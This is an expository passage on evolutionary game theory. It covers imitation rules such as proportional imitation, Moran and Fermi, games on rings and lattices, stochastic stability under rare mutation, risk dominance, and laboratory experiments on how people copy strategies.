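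In matching pennies, strict imitators cannot stop with both populations evenly split unless they start there. Suppose the females are evenly split and the males are one switch away from an even split. The males' payoffs depend only on the females, so both kinds of male earn the same and neither switches. The two kinds of female earn different payoffs, so the females move away from their even split. The same happens with the roles reversed. Galla simulated populations of 20 males and 20 females, and every run that did not start with both evenly split ended with both uniform.

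Large populations under the Moran process also become uniform eventually, but they can stay mixed for a long time. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, found that the pull toward the even split almost disappears near it, so populations drift freely there. Further out, the pull is strong enough to keep them away from the edges, where a strategy is lost. With 100 males, 100 females and w = 0.5, fewer than 0.1% of runs lost a strategy within 100 generations. Without selection, most would have lost one by then.

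## Does the outcome change when players copy only their neighbours on a network?

The outcome changes because two players with the same strategy can earn different amounts on a network. A hawk surrounded by doves earns more than a hawk surrounded by hawks. Hawks can therefore spread in one part of the network while they disappear from another, and the outcome depends on where the hawks are as well as how many there are.

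### How the rule works on a network

Each player plays one game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. The focal player then picks a neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more in total, copies it with probability

$$\frac{\pi_m-\pi_f}{k\,\Delta},$$

where k is the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours and $\Delta$ is now the range of payoffs in a single game. Dividing by k keeps the probability from exceeding 1 even if one of the players has far more neighbours than the other.

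Using total payoffs gives well-connected players an advantage when most payoffs are positive. Adding 1 to every payoff would change nothing in a well-mixed population, but on a network it would give a player with ten neighbours an extra 10 and a player with two an extra 2.

A player whose neighbours all use its own strategy has nothing new to copy, so only players with a neighbour using the other strategy can change. Uniform states are still absorbing. A mixed state is absorbing if and only if every pair of neighbours with different strategies earns the same payoff. Describing the population now requires knowing which players use A as well as how many, so ten players on a network have 1,024 possible states instead of eleven.

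### Players in a ring

*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* analyses a ring in which each player has two neighbours and all players update at the same time. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The table compares the total payoffs of a neighbouring cooperator and defector.

| Who is next to whom | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
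|---|---|---|
| A group of cooperators and a group of defectors | 1 + S | T |
| A group of cooperators and a lone defector | 1 + S | 2T |
| A lone cooperator and a group of defectors | 2S | T |
| A lone cooperator and a lone defector | 2S | 2T |

If T > S + 1, the defector earns more in every row, so a single defector eventually makes everyone defect. If T < S + 1, cooperators win wherever two groups meet, and a large ring with a random start almost always ends with everyone cooperating. The exceptions are two boundary lines, T = S + 1 and T = (S + 1)/2, on which both strategies can survive forever.

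Where two groups meet on a ring, the strategy that spreads is the one that earns more against one opponent of each kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is always defection. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, a stag hunter at the edge of a group earns 4 and the neighbouring hare hunter earns 6. A single hare hunter on a ring with nine stag hunters therefore leads them all to hunt hare, whereas everyone in a well-mixed group of ten ends up hunting stag if at least eight do so at the start.

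The ring also removes the lasting mixture in most Hawk-Dove games. With a prize of 1 and a loss from injury of 3, a dove at the edge of a group earns 0.5 and the neighbouring hawk earns 0, so doves almost always take over a large ring. If the loss is 1.5, the hawk earns 0.75 to the dove's 0.5, so hawks take over. A well-mixed population would stay mixed for a very long time or forever in both games.

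Cooper and colleagues also show that the ring settles quickly. When T > S + 1, their first theorem gives a time of order n, where n is the number of players, but their proof and summary give a sharper time of order log n. This is because all groups of cooperators shrink at the same time, and the longest group in a random ring has only about log n members. With 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, the longest group has about ten.

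When T is below (S + 1)/2, cooperation takes over in a time of order log n. When T is between (S + 1)/2 and S + 1, the upper bound on this time is of order n. This bound is conservative because the proof adds up the times of events that happen simultaneously.

### Why a run of four cooperators survives

When T is between (S + 1)/2 and S + 1, a group of cooperators beats a group of defectors but loses to a lone defector. The worst case for four cooperators in a row is therefore a lone defector on each side.

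1. The cooperators at the two ends earn 1 + S, which is less than the 2T that the lone defectors earn. Both may switch in the same step. The two in the middle cannot, because all their neighbours cooperate.
2. The remaining pair now has at least two defectors on each side. The nearest defectors have only one cooperating neighbour each, so they earn T instead of 2T. This is less than 1 + S, so the pair cannot shrink and may start to grow.

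A run of three can lose both ends and leave a lone cooperator, who then disappears if T > 2S.

The four are certain to survive if there are no other cooperators on the ring. Otherwise, another group of cooperators may expand towards the remaining pair until only one defector separates them, and cooperators on both sides can then copy that defector. Cooper and colleagues show that a pair can disappear this way, but they treat a run of four as permanent. On a ring of eight, such coincidences can eliminate all the cooperators. On a long ring, these coincidences would have to happen all the way round, so the theorem's conclusion still holds with near certainty.

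Cooperation also wins only if all players update at the same time. In this range of payoffs, a lone defector earns more than both neighbours and never switches, so defection disappears only if the last two defectors switch in the same step. If players updated one at a time, a large ring with a single group of defectors left would alternate between one and two defectors forever, much as eleven-player Hawk-Dove alternates between six and seven hawks.

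### Why the fate of one mutant can mislead

Ohtsuki and Nowak earlier calculated the fixation probability of a single mutant on rings. Cooper and colleagues object that this does not show what happens when several mutants appear together.

For example, let S = −0.2 and T = 0.5. A lone cooperator earns −0.4 and the neighbouring defectors earn 0.5, so cooperation disappears. Two adjacent cooperators earn 0.8 each, which is more than the defectors beside them earn. On a large ring where everyone else defects, cooperation's fixation probability is therefore 0 with one cooperator and 1 with two adjacent cooperators.

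In simulations with 100 players, the starting share of cooperators mattered for the same reason. When T was between 2S and S + 1 and a random 10% of players started as cooperators, about 60% of runs ended with everyone cooperating and the rest with everyone defecting. When 25% started as cooperators, more than 98% of runs ended in cooperation.

### Mixtures that freeze in place

When T = S + 1, neighbours at the border between two groups earn the same payoff, so they never copy each other. Lone cooperators still disappear, and lone defectors still convert their neighbours. Once every group has at least two members, no player changes strategy again.

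Galla's Hawk-Dove game, with a prize of 1 and a loss of 2, is exactly on this line. A dove and a hawk at a border each earn 1/2. In a well-mixed population of 100, the game stops at 51 hawks whatever mixture it starts from. On a ring, it can stop at many different mixtures, but never with more doves than it started with.

The frozen players do not all earn the same. A dove between two doves earns 1, and a hawk between two hawks loses 1. The hawk would gain by copying the dove, but has no dove as a neighbour.

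When T = (S + 1)/2, a lone defector earns the same as the cooperators on either side. Larger groups of defectors shrink to one member or disappear. The final state can therefore contain isolated defectors, each separated from the next by at least two cooperators. When T = S, a ring that alternates between cooperators and defectors is also frozen, but a population is only in this state if it starts there.

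A small change in the prize can destroy these mixtures. If the prize in Galla's game rises from 1 to 1.01, a hawk at a border earns 0.515 and the neighbouring dove earns 0.505. Hawks then take over the whole ring, whereas a well-mixed population of ten would stay mixed.

### Imitating neighbours or choosing the best reply

Under the best-response rule, a player chooses the action that would earn the most if the neighbours repeated their last actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action, so players who follow this rule without mistakes stay there. *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) compares the rule with proportional imitation in two games.

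In the best-shot game, each player decides whether to pay a cost c, between 0 and 1, for a good that their neighbours can also use. Everyone with access to the good gets 1, so a contributor earns 1 − c and a non-contributor next to a contributor earns 1.

Under proportional imitation, contributors may copy non-contributors, but non-contributors never copy contributors, so contributions disappear from any connected network unless everyone contributes at the start. Everyone then earns 0, which is not a Nash equilibrium because any player could earn 1 − c by contributing. As in Hawk-Dove, imitators overlook the effect of their own switch.

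Under best response, a player contributes only if no neighbour does. Cimini approximates the result by treating each player's neighbours as a random sample of the population. In a large random network with an average of $\bar k$ neighbours, the long-run share of contributors $\rho$ then satisfies

$$\rho=e^{-\bar k\rho}.$$

When players have five neighbours on average, about 27% of them contribute. If the cost is 0.5, the average payoff is about 0.67, higher than the 0.5 players would earn if everyone contributed.

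Mistakes can reverse the outcome of imitation. Suppose a player has probability $\varepsilon$ of copying a neighbour who did no better. Contributors still copy non-contributors with probability c, but non-contributors now copy contributors with probability $\varepsilon$. In Cimini's approximation, contributing disappears if $\varepsilon<c$ and takes over if $\varepsilon>c$. Universal contribution is not a Nash equilibrium, because any player could stop contributing and still benefit from the neighbours' contributions.

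In a finite population, the outcome is less certain near the threshold. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and one player updates at a time, the number of contributors falls $c/\varepsilon$ times as often as it rises. If this ratio is 1.1 and half the players contribute at the start, contributors take over with probability 0.28 among 20 players, but only 0.008 among 100.

Cimini's other example is a coordination game. A cooperator earns $\alpha$ for each cooperating neighbour and loses c, while a defector earns 0. Without mistakes, proportional imitation leads to full cooperation if the starting share of cooperators is above $c/(\alpha\bar k)$ and to full defection if it is below. For c = 0.8, $\alpha$ = 0.2 and ten neighbours, the threshold is 40%. Imitation works better here than in the best-shot game because players benefit from doing the same as their neighbours.

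Mistakes make the balance point attractive in Cimini's approximation. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and exactly ten neighbours each, populations that start with between 30% and 50% cooperators move towards 40%. Close to the balance point, the payoff gap is so small that players copy a better-paid neighbour less often than they copy a worse-paid one by mistake. This depends on an oddity of the rule, which applies the fixed probability $\varepsilon$ only to neighbours who did no better. If players made the same mistakes whichever neighbour did better, the mistakes would cancel out on average and the balance point would repel the population as before. A finite population with these mistakes must still become uniform eventually.

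### When neighbours want different things

*Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (Mazzoli and Sánchez, 2017) simulates coordination games in which players disagree about which action is better. A player earns more for matching a neighbour on the player's own favourite action than on the other action, but less than twice as much.

With proportional imitation on random networks of 100 players, both actions survived only when each camp contained roughly 40% to 60% of the players. Otherwise, everyone adopted the action the larger camp preferred. Both actions survived in almost all settings on scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours.

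These results come from only ten runs per setting. In the best-response simulations, mixed outcomes became much rarer when the population grew from 100 to 1,000, so the same might happen under imitation.

Imitation is also less useful when preferences differ. A neighbour may have earned more only because they like the action or have more partners.

### Comparing the rules on lattices

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) compared several rules on the same networks. They used 10,000 players, half of them initially cooperators, on lattices where each player had four, six or eight neighbours. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gave 1,681 games, and ran each game 100 times for 10,000 generations.

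The table shows how lattices with six or eight neighbours changed the level of cooperation compared with a well-mixed population. Under "copy the best neighbour", players always adopt the strategy of their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than they did.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | almost no change | much higher | lower |
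| Moran | almost no change | slightly higher | little change |
| Fermi, strong selection | almost no change | much higher | lower |
| Fermi, weak selection | almost no change | little change | little change |
| Copy the best neighbour | higher in many games | almost full cooperation | higher in many games |

The network's effect under proportional imitation depends on clustering, the probability that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. This probability is 0 on the lattice with four neighbours, 0.4 with six and about 0.43 with eight. Without clustering, the lattice gave nearly the same results as a random network with the same number of neighbours. Adding a few long-distance links to the lattices barely changed either the clustering or the outcome.

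Clustering helps cooperators stay together, so cooperators make up a larger share of a typical cooperator's neighbours than of the whole population. In a Stag Hunt, this can lift some neighbourhoods above the threshold for cooperation even if the population as a whole is below it, and those neighbourhoods then expand. In Snowdrift, extra cooperators nearby make defection more profitable, so groups of cooperators break up before they grow large.

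### Why copying the best neighbour is different

In 1992, Nowak and May found that a lattice greatly increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice often reduced it in Snowdrift, although Snowdrift is usually more favourable to cooperation. The imitation rules also differed, with Nowak and May's players copying their highest-scoring neighbour and Hauert and Doebeli's using proportional imitation.

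*Evolutionary game theory* separates the two explanations by testing both rules in both games on a lattice where each player has eight neighbours. In Snowdrift with S = 2 − T, the lattice increased cooperation for T below about 1.7 when players copied the best neighbour, but only below about 1.15 under proportional imitation. The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on T in a similar way, so the disagreement came mainly from the rule.

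Copying the best neighbour can help cooperators advance along a straight border with defectors. On the lattice with eight neighbours, a cooperator at the border has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours, so it earns 5 + 3S. A defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. The cooperators therefore earn more if T − S < 5/3. In that case, when everyone copies the best neighbour, all the defectors along the border switch together and the border stays straight as it advances.

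Under proportional imitation, players switch at different times, so the border becomes ragged. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.3 and T = 1.2, cooperators along a straight border earn 4.1 and defectors earn 3.6. But a defector left behind with five cooperating neighbours earns 6, and some of the cooperators nearby may switch back to defecting.

A ragged border can also help cooperation if players use a mixture of rules. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1. Everyone ended up defecting whether players always used proportional imitation or always copied the best neighbour. But when players chose between the two rules at random each time, almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of probabilities of choosing each rule.

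At a straight border in this game, cooperators earn 2.9 and defectors earn 3.3, so cooperators cannot advance when players copy their best neighbour. Proportional imitation occasionally creates a kink in the border, where a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours earns 4.6 and a defector with four earns 4.4. Defectors who copy their best neighbour then switch to cooperating, and the kink spreads along the border.

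### What survives a change of rule

The most robust effect of clustered lattices is to increase cooperation in the Stag Hunt. The increase varies in size but occurs under proportional imitation, the Moran rule, the Fermi rule with strong selection, and copying the best neighbour. The increase in the Prisoner's Dilemma is much less robust, and *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) found that it occurred only when players copied the best neighbour.

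These findings contradict an earlier study by Hauert, which concluded that the effect of a lattice was almost independent of the rule. Roca and colleagues point out that Hauert simulated about 2,600 players for only 48 generations, whereas populations of that size need well over 1,000 generations to settle.

Scale-free networks also robustly increase cooperation in Snowdrift. According to *Evolutionary game theory*, this happens because well-connected players earn a lot and their neighbours copy them. A well-connected defector then loses the cooperators it was exploiting, while a well-connected cooperator earns even more. The effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt depends much more on the update rule.

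Both robust effects largely disappear under best response or weak selection. Players using best response react to their neighbours' actions, so a well-connected neighbour's success does not influence them. Under weak selection, players copy almost at random, which breaks up the groups that cooperators need.

Even under weak selection, the rule can still decide the outcome. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that on a random network where everyone has k neighbours, the population behaves like a well-mixed one with S replaced by S + D and T by T − D. For the Fermi rule, D = (S − T + 1)/(k − 2). This is negative in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection still wins. Under a version of the Moran process in which neighbours compete to replace a randomly chosen player,

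$$D=\frac{k+3(S-T+1)}{(k+3)(k-2)}.$$

When each player has four neighbours, and S = −0.05 and T = 1.05, the adjustment to the payoffs is about 0.26. It raises S to 0.21 and lowers T to 0.79, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

The Moran rule also did better than proportional imitation in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014), where players in a networked Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes copied a neighbour without regard to payoffs. As this copying became more common, cooperation fell quickly under proportional imitation and more slowly under the Moran rule. The final states no longer changed, so the average share of cooperators was the fraction of runs that ended with everyone cooperating. A reported average of 30% cooperation can therefore mean that 30% of populations cooperate fully and the rest not at all.

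## Which states survive when players sometimes try something new?

A population of pure imitators that reaches an absorbing state stays there. But if players also mutate now and then, no state is permanent, so the important quantity is the share of time the population spends in each state.

In the examples below, the player whose turn it is switches to the other strategy with probability μ and otherwise follows the usual rule. These switches can bring back a lost strategy, unlike the copying mistakes in the best-shot game.

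### A long-run distribution

With mutation, the number of A players can rise from any state below N and fall from any state above 0. The population can therefore reach any state from any other, and the share of time it spends in each settles at a value that does not depend on where it started. Foster and colleagues include mutation in their models partly for this reason. Without mutation, the long-run average share of cooperators under the Moran process or the Fermi rule is not well defined.

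With two strategies, the distribution is easy to calculate at any mutation rate. Over a long time, the population must go from n − 1 to n about as often as it goes back. If $p_n$ is the share of time with n players of A, then

$$p_{n-1}\,T^+(n-1)=p_n\,T^-(n).$$

When mutation is very rare, the population usually settles through copying before the next mutant appears. It therefore spends almost all its time in the states, or larger closed classes, where it could end up without mutation. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* defines a state as stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink toward zero as mutation becomes rarer. Some absorbing states are not stochastically stable because the population leaves them much more easily than it leaves others.

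### Reducing the process to a few states

Fudenberg and Imhof used this to build a smaller Markov chain whose only states are the uniform ones, one for each strategy. The probability of moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the probability that a j-mutant appears, multiplied by the fixation probability of a single j player. In the limit of rare mutation, the chain's long-run distribution gives the share of time the full process spends in each uniform state.

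With two strategies and equally likely mutations, the population spends a share $\phi_A/(\phi_A+\phi_B)$ of its time at all-A, where $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the probabilities that a single A or B player takes over. Under the Fermi rule, the ratio of the two probabilities is simple, because each state contributes a factor of $e^{wD(n)}$:

$$\frac{\phi_A}{\phi_B}=\exp\Big(w\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}D(n)\Big)=\exp\Big(w\Big[\tfrac{N-2}{2}(a+b-c-d)+b-c\Big]\Big).$$

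For the ten stag and hare hunters, the expression in square brackets is 4 × (−2) − 3 = −11. At a selection strength of 1, a lone hare hunter takes over with probability 0.14 and a lone stag hunter with probability 0.0000024. The population therefore spends about 60,000 times as long hunting only hare as hunting only stag. At a strength of 0.1, the ratio is $e^{1.1}$, or about 3, so everyone hunts stag a quarter of the time.

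The method is most useful when there are many states. Veller and Hayward, who extended it to several populations, give the example of two populations of 20 players with four strategies each. The full process has about three million states, and the reduced one has 16.

In the inspection game, rare mutations take the populations through the four final states in turn. In each state, only one kind of mutant can spread, and it always takes over. If mutations are rare enough and equally likely among citizens and inspectors at each step, the populations spend a quarter of their time in each state, so half the time all citizens are criminals, whatever the penalty.

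The relative frequency of different mutations can greatly affect how much time a population spends at each strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof calculated an example with three strategies under the Moran process, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. With ten players and equal mutation rates, the population spends 72%, 6% and 22% of its time at the first, second and third strategies. If players of the second strategy make mistakes a hundred times less often than the others, its share rises from 6% to 87%.

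### What the method assumes

Fudenberg and Imhof's basic theorem has the following conditions:

- Without mutation, the process is an imitation dynamic as they define it: absent strategies stay absent, and every mixed state is transient.
- The probability that a single mutant appears in a uniform population is proportional to the mutation rate when that rate is small. It may be zero for some kinds of mutant.
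- The probability that two or more appear in the same step is negligible by comparison.
- The reduced chain has exactly one long-run distribution.

They also assume that transition probabilities change continuously with the mutation rate, and that mutation connects all the states.

Under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs, a lone defector in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma always takes over, and a lone cooperator never does. The population therefore spends almost all its time defecting.

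In ten-player Hawk-Dove, the condition on mixed states fails because six hawks and four doves form an absorbing state. Fudenberg and Imhof's more general theorem allows absorbing states of any kind, so we can add this mixture to the reduced chain. A single mutant in either uniform population leads the population to the mixture. If one player mutates in the mixture, copying restores it. The population therefore spends almost all its time at six hawks and four doves.

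With eleven players, the population alternates between six and seven hawks, so neither state is absorbing and even the general theorem does not apply. The same reasoning still works if we treat the two states as one.

The three versions of imitation lead to quite different results in the same game when mutation is rare enough.

| Rule, ten players | Stag Hunt | Hawk-Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict imitation, average payoffs | all hare | six hawks, four doves |
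| Strict imitation, single encounters | all hare | all hawks |
| Fermi rule, strength 1 | all hare 99.998% of the time | all hawks 73%, all doves 27% |

With single encounters, a lone stag hunter never takes over the population but a lone hare hunter sometimes does, so the reduced chain spends all its time in the state where everyone hunts hare. Similarly, hawks take over because the last hawk never switches.

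### Counting mutations in the Stag Hunt

The top left entry of the table needs a different argument. When stag and hare hunters compare average payoffs under strict proportional imitation, a single mutant of either type never takes over a population of the other. The reduced chain therefore never moves, so every distribution over its two states is a long-run distribution, and the method does not determine which state survives.

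We can count the mutations needed to leave each uniform state. The balance point is 7.75 stag hunters. If everyone hunts hare, eight players have to mutate before copying favours stag. If everyone hunts stag, three mutations reduce the number of stag hunters to seven, and copying then favours hare. The mutations can happen over several steps, as long as they come faster than copying reverses them.

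Each required mutation contributes a factor of μ. Multiplying the exact transition probabilities gives

$$\frac{p_{10}}{p_0}\approx 41\,\frac{\mu^8}{\mu^3}=41\,\mu^5,$$

where $p_{10}$ is the share of time at all-stag and $p_0$ the share at all-hare. If one update in a thousand is a mutation, the population spends more than 20 trillion times as long hunting only hare. Halving the mutation rate multiplies this ratio by 32. Under the Fermi rule, by contrast, the ratio approaches a fixed number, about 60,000 at a strength of 1, because one mutation is enough to leave either state.

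The waiting times differ just as much. At the same mutation rate, ten strict imitators who all hunt stag continue to do so for about 19,000 generations on average, compared with about 700 under the Fermi rule. Ten who all hunt hare continue for more than $10^{17}$ generations, compared with tens of millions under the Fermi rule. In both cases, the long-run prediction is that everyone hunts hare, but a group that starts with stag may not reach that state within any period of interest. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (2012) studies how long a process with mutation takes to approach its long-run distribution.

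The change to hare hunting happens faster on a ring, because a single hare hunter can convert all the stag hunters. It therefore takes only one mutation instead of three.

The number of mutations needed can also depend on population size. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* considers a stag hunt in which three people play each game. If the whole population has only three members, going from hare to stag takes three mutations and going back takes one, so hare hunting is stochastically stable. With the same payoffs and a large enough population, stag hunting is stochastically stable instead.

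The results above assume a constant mutation rate. If players experiment less and less over time, the group may get stuck in one state. *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations* (2026) proves that the time shares still converge if mutation fades slowly enough. In the ten-player Stag Hunt, the chance of leaving all-stag in one step is roughly proportional to $\mu^3$. If $\mu$ falls as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far, this chance falls as $t^{-3/2}$. The sum of these chances over all steps is finite, so the group may hunt stag forever.

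### Risk dominance

In a coordination game, a strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. A is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d. In the example, hunting hare is risk-dominant, since 3 + 3 > 4 + 0. The outcome in which everyone hunts stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives everyone a higher payoff than the alternative.

In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that needs fewer than half the players to become the better choice. It is therefore favoured, because the population needs fewer mutations to reach it than to leave it. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, introduced this argument to game theory in 1993 for players who usually choose a best reply. Strict proportional imitation with average payoffs gives the same result because the population again moves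 in only one direction on each side of the balance point.

The Fermi rule also favours the risk-dominant strategy in large populations, but for a different reason. The exponent in its fixation ratio grows with N in proportion to a + b − c − d, so the sign of that expression determines which strategy is favoured.

The Moran process can favour a strategy that is neither risk-dominant nor payoff-dominant. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which A earns a = 16 against A and b = 8 against B, while B earns c = 1 against A and d = 24 against B. B is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, but if fitness equals payoff and mutation is very rare, a population of 100 spends about nine million times as long at all-A as at all-B. A lone B player among A players has about a sixteenth of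 their fitness, while a lone A player among B players has a third of theirs. Under the Fermi rule at selection strength 1, the same population spends about $e^{42}$ times as long at all-B as at all-A. Strict imitators with average payoffs also favour B, because it takes 52 mutations to leave all-B and 49 to leave all-A.

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) had already questioned risk dominance with a model of aspiration and imitation. Each player occasionally compares their average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. A player who falls short drops their strategy and copies a random member of the population, regardless of that member's payoff. Players can therefore abandon the better strategy, and a single mutant can eventually take over.

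One of their examples gives the following chances of abandoning a strategy:

| | against X | against Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Y** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The two rows have the same average, so neither strategy is risk-dominant. But when nearly everyone plays X, hardly anyone is dissatisfied, which makes X very hard to displace. The odds in its favour grow by a factor of about 4/3 for each player added to a large population. Binmore and Samuelson then change the numbers slightly so that Y is risk-dominant and no probability is exactly zero, and X still wins. Counting mutations measures how far the population has to move but leaves out how strongly selection opposes each step, which also matters here.

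Noisy learning also shortens the wait. Binmore and Samuelson compare the models with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.001, in a game where 33 opponents must play the risk-dominant strategy before it becomes the best reply. The expected wait is about $10^{72}$ periods if players choose best replies and 300,000 if they follow the aspiration rule. Strict proportional imitation with average payoffs has the same problem as best replies, since only further mutations can move the population toward the strategy with the lower payoff.

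### How rare is rare enough?

The reduction works only if the population usually becomes uniform before another mutant appears. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, measured the reduction's error under the Fermi rule by comparing the exact long-run distribution with the approximate one. In games without a stable mixture, a mutation rate well below 1/(N ln N) is low enough. For 100 players, that threshold is about 1/460.

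When there is a stable mixture, absorption takes exponentially long, so mutation has to be exponentially rare for the population to be uniform most of the time. Wu and colleagues give a limit of order $e^{-N}/\sqrt N$, leaving out payoff-dependent constants that matter in practice. In Galla's Hawk-Dove game under the Fermi rule at strength 1, the exponent is about N/8. A population of ten is uniform most of the time if the mutation rate is below roughly one in 100, but for a population of 100 the rate has to be below about one in 22 million. Above the limit for its size, a population spends less than half its time in the uniform states described by the figures of 73% for all hawks and 27% for all doves.

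Wu and colleagues extend their result to other copying rules whose probability of copying is smooth and strictly increasing. This condition excludes strict proportional imitation. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports a similar difficulty under the Moran process, finding that populations in coexistence games remain mixed at mutation rates as low as $1/N^3$.

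The prediction for such games therefore depends on which limit we take first. The population is almost always uniform if mutation becomes rare while the population size stays fixed, but it remains near the mixture if the population grows while the mutation rate stays fixed. Binmore and Samuelson prefer to take the large-population limit first, because accidental extinction matters little in large populations. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) assumes that each strategy has at least one committed player who never switches, so no strategy can die out and both orders give the same prediction. Under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs, a large Hawk-Dove population stays near the mixture in either order even without committed players.

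When mutation is common, we need the full distribution, meaning the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. With two strategies, we can calculate it directly by balancing the moves that increase the number of players using one strategy against the moves that decrease it. With many strategies, researchers usually have to simulate. Nowak notes that many studies of repeated games instead assume that mutation is vanishingly rare.

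For large populations, we can add mutation to the replicator equation. Under strict proportional imitation, it becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{x(1-x)(\pi_A-\pi_B)}{\Delta}+\mu(1-2x),$$

where x is the share of A players. The last term pulls the population towards an even split. In the Stag Hunt with a mutation rate of 1%, a population that starts with everyone hunting stag settles at about 97% stag hunters. If the rate exceeds about 2.4%, mutation creates hare hunters faster than copying can convert them, and the population ends up hunting mostly hare from any starting point.

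## Do people copy in proportion to payoff differences?

In laboratory experiments, people switch more readily to another player's strategy if that player earned much more than they did. But they also often switch to strategies that earned less, or that nobody around them is using. These exceptions matter in the long run because a single player who tries an absent strategy ends a uniform state.

### Copying in a market game

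Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, compared Schlag's rule with always copying the best result. They had 162 participants play 60 rounds of a game in groups of three. Each participant chose among five actions, without knowing that these represented how much a firm produces or how the payoffs worked. Participants each kept one of three roles, and the groups changed every round. A third of the participants saw what their two rivals had chosen and earned, a third saw the results of players with the same role in other groups, and a third saw both.

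Among participants who changed their action, the chance of choosing the best action they had observed rose with the payoff difference. A gap of 100 points, in a game where players typically earned 600 to 800, added 5.5 percentage points for those who saw their rivals, 2.5 for those who saw players in the same role and 1.6 for those who saw both. The player's own payoff had little separate effect. The effect of the gap supports Schlag's rule over always copying the best, because the size of the gap wouldn't matter to someone who always copied the best. But it doesn't establish that people copy in proportion to the gap, because an S-shaped curve also fits the data, and payoffs explain less than a tenth of the variation in these choices.

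Schlag's rule does less well at predicting whether participants changed their action. Among those who saw players in the same role, the condition closest to Schlag's model, participants' own payoffs influenced this decision about four times as much as the best payoff they observed. This is closer to the dissatisfaction rule described earlier, which depends only on the player's own payoff.

Participants switched to an action that had done worse than their own in only 8.3% of choices, compared with 16% if they had chosen at random. However, the 8.3% is a share of all choices, including those where participants kept their action. They changed it in about 59% of choices, and the published percentages imply the following breakdown.

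| New action | Share of all changes |
|---|---|
| Not observed in the previous round | 57% |
| The best action observed | 23% |
| Better than the player's own, but not the best | 6% |
| Worse than the player's own | 14% |

In about a third of the cases where participants switched to an action they had observed, that action had done worse than their own. Some of these switches were probably experiments that happened to match someone else's choice. Participants had good reason to experiment, because they had to discover the payoffs for themselves.

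### Switching with nobody to copy

People experiment even when they know the payoffs. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 25 rounds. They played in groups of 16 on a grid, each with four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in ten they changed every round. For each neighbour, a player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. After each round, the students saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

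In the groups with fixed neighbours, the chance of switching rose with the payoff difference, and Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 1.20. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. When the best-paid neighbour playing the other strategy earned the same as the player, separate fitted curves give a 53% chance of switching for cooperators and 31% for defectors. Both probabilities fall if the neighbour earned less, but neither reaches zero.

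Players also switched when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Defectors did so in 25% of 1,400 cases, and cooperators in 28% of only 45 cases. Many defectors who switched when next to a poorer cooperator may therefore not have been copying anyone, which makes it hard to tell how often people copy a player who earned less.

At first, 38% of choices differed from what copying the best-paid neighbour would predict. This share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end. But there were only two options, so a random choice would match the prediction half the time. In the model Traulsen and colleagues fitted, about 76% of choices are therefore random at first and 30% at the end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites the 38% as the share of strategic changes that imitation doesn't explain, but it is the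 initial share of all choices, including choices not to change.

The rate of experimentation may be lower in other games. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, simulated a similar game and found that random switching raised average payoffs over 25 rounds, because without it the pattern of cooperators and defectors soon froze. They suggest that people might experiment less where it doesn't raise payoffs.

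Alternatively, defectors may have returned to cooperation to encourage their neighbours to do the same. That would make more sense with fixed neighbours than with new ones every round. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found no significant difference in experimentation between the two kinds of group.

### Copying or conditional cooperation?

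The same reanalysis found that players made the same choice as their best-paid neighbour about 75% of the time. But defection was almost always the best-paid choice, so anyone who defected appeared to be copying. To allow for this, Grujić and colleagues randomly rearranged the players on the grid 10,000 times while keeping each player's sequence of choices. The real players matched their best-paid neighbour only slightly more often than the rearranged ones, though the difference was statistically significant.

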